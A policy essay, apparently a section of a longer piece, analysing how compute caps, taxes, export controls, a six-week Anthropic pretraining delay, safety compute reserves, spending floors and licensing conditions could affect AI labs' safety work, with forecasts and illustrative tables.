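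Research and development continued, however, which is the main reason the delay may do little to slow dangerous capabilities. A lab that isn't pretraining can still improve its existing models, run experiments and look for better algorithms, perhaps with the chips it had reserved for the delayed run. Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of its length. They think the true figure is slightly higher (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway, which nobody outside the company can check.

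A less drastic measure may do more, such as Anthropic's commitment to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
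| 60 to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants by law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are also forecasts from Lifland's group, and they assume the wait applies throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development. Such a wait recurs with every new model, whereas Anthropic has delayed only one pretraining run. The wait also keeps the best AI agents out of capabilities research for a while.

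We can learn little from the two-to-three-day forecast about how much safety work Anthropic gets done. Engineers who need six weeks to secure the model's weights will have six weeks, whether or not dangerous capabilities are delayed. The staff moves may matter even more. If 100 people stay in their new teams, safety gains about 100 person-years of work each year, and capabilities research loses the same amount.

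So a leading lab did use part of a small lead for safety. It is less clear that chip controls made this possible, because Anthropic's closest rivals were American and the controls don't hold those back. Still, Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, so he might well have decided differently if a Chinese lab had been two weeks behind. Anthropic is also unusually committed to safety, and other leading labs might use a lead to release products sooner.

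OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had forced OpenAI to stop training for a time earlier in the year, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That pause had nothing to do with a lead. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that one-off decisions to slow down were not enough. He wanted labs to slow down in ways outsiders could predict and verify, and to use the time to build preventive controls that still seemed to be missing.

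### Slowing every lab

General limits would let a lab slow down without losing its place, so supporters argue that labs would give up less by doing safety work. A lab that tests a model for an extra month loses fewer customers if its rivals have little new to offer in that time. If every lab progresses half as fast, a lead that used to last two months lasts four. Amodei made a similar case in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that labs should improve capabilities more slowly so that work to prevent harm has time to keep up.

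This is the best argument for general limits, but it applies to time, not to chips. When a cap makes chips scarce, each one becomes more valuable, so a lab gives up more by assigning one to safety. American mines became safer when their product was worth less, but a cap on compute doesn't make a better model worth less to its owner. A general cap should therefore help safety work that mostly needs people or time, such as careful testing and security, but it could hurt work that needs chips, such as monitoring, interpretability and safety research by AI agents.

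The design of the cap matters too. If every lab loses a fifth of its compute, the gaps between them stay roughly the same. If no lab may use more than a fixed amount, the cap restricts only the largest labs, and smaller ones can catch up. The leaders would then have less time to work on safety without losing their lead.

A tax on compute would reduce labs' cash as well as the number of chips they can use. If a government had taxed compute at 50% in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic had still bought the same amount, it would have paid about $4.5 billion in tax. Its cash flow for those six months was $3.9 billion, according to Mowshowitz, so it would have lost about $0.6 billion, which it could easily afford. OpenAI already needs investors to cover its losses, and the same tax could increase those losses by several billion dollars. Studies of other industries suggest that safety suffers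 most at organisations in OpenAI's position. A government could reduce the harm to safety by spending the tax revenue on safety research that all labs can use.

Lifland prefers a cap on the compute that labs use for AI research and development. Such a cap wouldn't limit the compute used to serve customers, which matters because labs can otherwise respond to a shortage by moving chips from customers to research. The cap would protect safety only if safety research didn't count towards it.

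A limit on compute would be general only if China joined. Anthropic warned in its stock market filing that stricter Western rules could let competitors in less regulated regions grow faster, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026). Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far more than America's lead over China allows, and so would probably require an international agreement. His group has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). But it also thinks regulation could sensibly start in the US, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

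Fudan University in Shanghai has published a summary of a report that proposes that leading labs in several countries pause at the same time, with checks that each has stopped. The report argues that a lab that paused alone would fall behind and achieve much less.

### Better algorithms in place of chips

A lab with fewer chips can try to get more out of each one. A training method that reaches the same performance with half the compute helps the lab as much as doubling its chips would. But testing new methods also takes compute, so a compute restriction slows the search for more efficient ones.

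A rough estimate is that a lab with five times less compute, and the same researchers, would make algorithmic progress about half as fast. It treats the speed of progress as

speed = k·L^0.5·C^0.5

where L is the work of the researchers, C is the compute for their experiments and k is a constant. Dividing C by 5 divides the speed by the square root of 5, or about 2.2. Survey figures suggest a slightly lower exponent for compute, 0.43, which gives almost exactly 2.

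If AI did all the research, a lab that lost chips would lose researchers as well as experiments. Extra AI researchers working in parallel bring diminishing returns, so L would fall by less than a factor of five. By the formula, progress would be about 3.3 times slower. The estimate is rounded up to 3.5 because the AI researchers might also work more slowly or less well.

To see what this means, suppose that better algorithms normally let a lab do three times as much with the same chips each year.

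| Who does the research | Slowdown from losing four fifths of compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Time to make up for the lost compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 2 times | 1.7 times | 2.9 years |
| AI | 3.5 times | 1.4 times | 5.1 years |

A restricted lab could therefore return to its old level in a few years, but its unrestricted rivals would have advanced by then. It could catch up only by copying their methods or finding better ones. Compute restrictions should also become more effective as AI takes over research, slowing both capabilities and AI-run safety research more than they would today.

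Scarce chips give a lab more reason to put its best people on saving compute, and some of them might otherwise have worked on safety. A method that uses less compute can also help safety, for example if a monitor then needs only half as many chips. Carlsmith also warns of an "overhang". If limits hold for years and then end, labs could suddenly apply several years of improvements in algorithms to far more compute, and society would have little time to adjust.

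### Limiting only large training runs

A government could cap the size of training runs without limiting a lab's total compute, which would leave the lab with spare chips. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 30 for its largest training run. One rule cuts its total to 80, while another lets it keep all 100 but use no more than 10 for that run. Assume that under either rule, the lab divides the compute it can still allocate freely in the same proportions as before.

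| Use of compute | Before | Total cut to 80 | Largest run limited to 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers | 45 | 36 | 57.9 |
| Largest training run | 30 | 24 | 10 |
| Other capabilities research | 20 | 16 | 25.7 |
| Safety | 5 | 4 | 6.4 |

Safety compute falls by a fifth under the cut but rises by more than a quarter under the limit on large runs. That limit leaves the lab with fewer attractive uses for its chips, so it gives up less by assigning each one to safety.

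Other capabilities research, however, gains just as much in percentage terms. By the square-root rule, algorithmic progress would speed up by about 13%, and better algorithms would weaken the limit. If the compute needed for a given result fell to a third each year, a result that requires too large a run today would fit under the limit next year, so the government would have to keep lowering the limit. A lab could also pretrain a smaller model and use the spare chips for further training.

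Anthropic's delay resembles a temporary limit of this kind, which is one reason to take the two-to-three-day forecast seriously. A permanent limit would have a larger effect, because a lab couldn't wait six weeks and then start the run. It would restrict only labs that can afford the largest runs, so smaller rivals would catch up. The leading labs might then have more spare compute for safety but feel less free to take their time.

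### When Anthropic could not sell its models

In June 2026, US government restrictions briefly left Anthropic with plenty of chips but two models it couldn't sell, the opposite of a compute shortage. On Friday 12 June, the government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It had released Fable widely only that week.

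Two weeks later the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos again, according to Fortune (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

If all its sales had stopped for those 19 days, Anthropic would have lost about $2.4 billion. The real loss was probably much smaller, because it could still sell older models. It had ample cash, and the chips meant for Fable's customers were free for other work. So it had neither of the shortages that might lead a lab to cut safety.

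Anthropic did have a strong reason to do more safety work. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the government had acted because it was worried about jailbreaks, techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Afterwards Anthropic promised more testing with the government before releases, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. The owners of American nuclear plants have a similar incentive to satisfy their regulator.

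The incentive works only if the lab knows what it has to fix. Anthropic complained that the order gave no details of the security concern, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. A ban on sales to a whole country, regardless of how safe the model is, would reduce a lab's revenue without giving it any extra reason to improve safety.

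We can't check whether Anthropic's safety share rose, because its only public figure for safety research covers a week in mid-July, after the controls had ended.

Longer controls could do real damage at a weaker company. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors government actions could cost it revenue and harm its reputation. Foreign customers now have a reason to keep a supplier outside the United States, which helps Chinese labs even after access returns. But a ban on foreign sales may hurt Chinese labs most, because they rely increasingly on customers abroad and have far less cash. If Beijing limited model exports, their safety work could suffer more than Anthropic's did under the American controls.

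### Setting compute aside for safety

A government that restricts compute could protect safety work by reserving some compute for it. How much this protects depends on whether the rule sets a share or an amount. If a lab uses 5 of its 100 units for safety and a cap cuts its total to 80, reserving a 5% share would protect only 4 units, one fewer than reserving the current amount.

| Rule | Safety compute after the cut | Main weakness |
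| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 5% of the total | 4 or more | The minimum falls with the total |
| At least 5 units | 5 or more | Becomes trivial if the lab grows |
| Up to 10 extra units, for safety only | Up to 10, even if safety gets none of the 80 | Labs have reason to relabel other work as safety |

The exemption in the last row gives labs the best incentives. Chips used for safety don't count against the lab's allowance for products and research, so the lab's only cost is renting them. But the exemption also rewards a lab for calling ordinary training "alignment". Inspectors could refuse to exempt any work that also makes models more capable, as Dean and Larsen's accounting rule would. That would exclude some useful safety work, though an exemption matters most for work with no commercial value. Inspectors would also need to check individual computing jobs, not just the lab's total compute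 use.

Something similar could answer the complaint that chip controls deprive Chinese safety research of computing power. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* suggests that the United States could ban chip sales but give Chinese companies broad access to chips over the internet, with checks for dangerous uses. A narrower version would offer access only for safety research. The US government moved the other way in November 2026, when it restricted remote access. Such an offer would also help only labs that want to do more safety research than their own government requires, and the Shanghai interviews suggest there may be few of them.

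### Spending floors

A minimum safety budget set in money covers staff, outside testers and security as well as chips, so it suits the many kinds of safety work that need little compute. If someone had checked the accounts, it would also have exposed the kind of neglect that OpenAI's 20% promise did not prevent.

But if the price of compute doubles, a fixed floor of $100 million buys half as many chip-hours, just when a lab has most reason to do the minimum. Linking the floor to total spending would help, because the total rises with the compute bill. Labs could still meet it with work that achieves little, such as safety courses that nobody needs. An auditor would also struggle to separate supervision, which made up most of the Ontario employers' safety spending, from ordinary management. Labs that already spend more than the minimum might also come to treat it as enough.

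### Testing as a condition of a license

A license condition would regulate what a lab does rather than what it spends. A lab would have to test its models for dangerous abilities before it could start a large training run, release a model or buy restricted chips. Amodei wants American law to require risk assessments whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. He also wants tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and independent evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. Lifland supports all three. Carlsmith thinks labs should have to make a case for safety at least as detailed as those required for nuclear power or commercial flight, and get a neutral third party to approve it.

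Evidence from other industries supports a license more than the other designs, because inspectors who can stop work seem to protect safety better than budgets do. A lab that must pass a test before releasing its model will find chips for the test even when chips are scarce. The tests cost little compared with training, and the delay they cause hurts a lab less if its rivals have to wait too.

Passing the tests could still crowd out other safety work, as pollution rules seem to have done in Chinese industry. A lab short of engineers could drop safety research that isn't required for a license. A regulator also can't test for dangers that nobody knows how to measure. Lifland expects disputes over which models to block because risk assessment is so immature, and partly for that reason prefers caps on research compute to rules that depend on a model's measured risk.

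Export licenses could carry the same condition. The rules for H200 sales to China required an American laboratory to test the chips, and they could also have required buyers to test their models. A Chinese lab would then get more compute by doing more safety work. Beijing might refuse, especially if the condition let American inspectors into Chinese labs. It held up most H200 sales even without such a condition. Beijing would more easily accept a Chinese or international tester, but Washington would have to trust the results.
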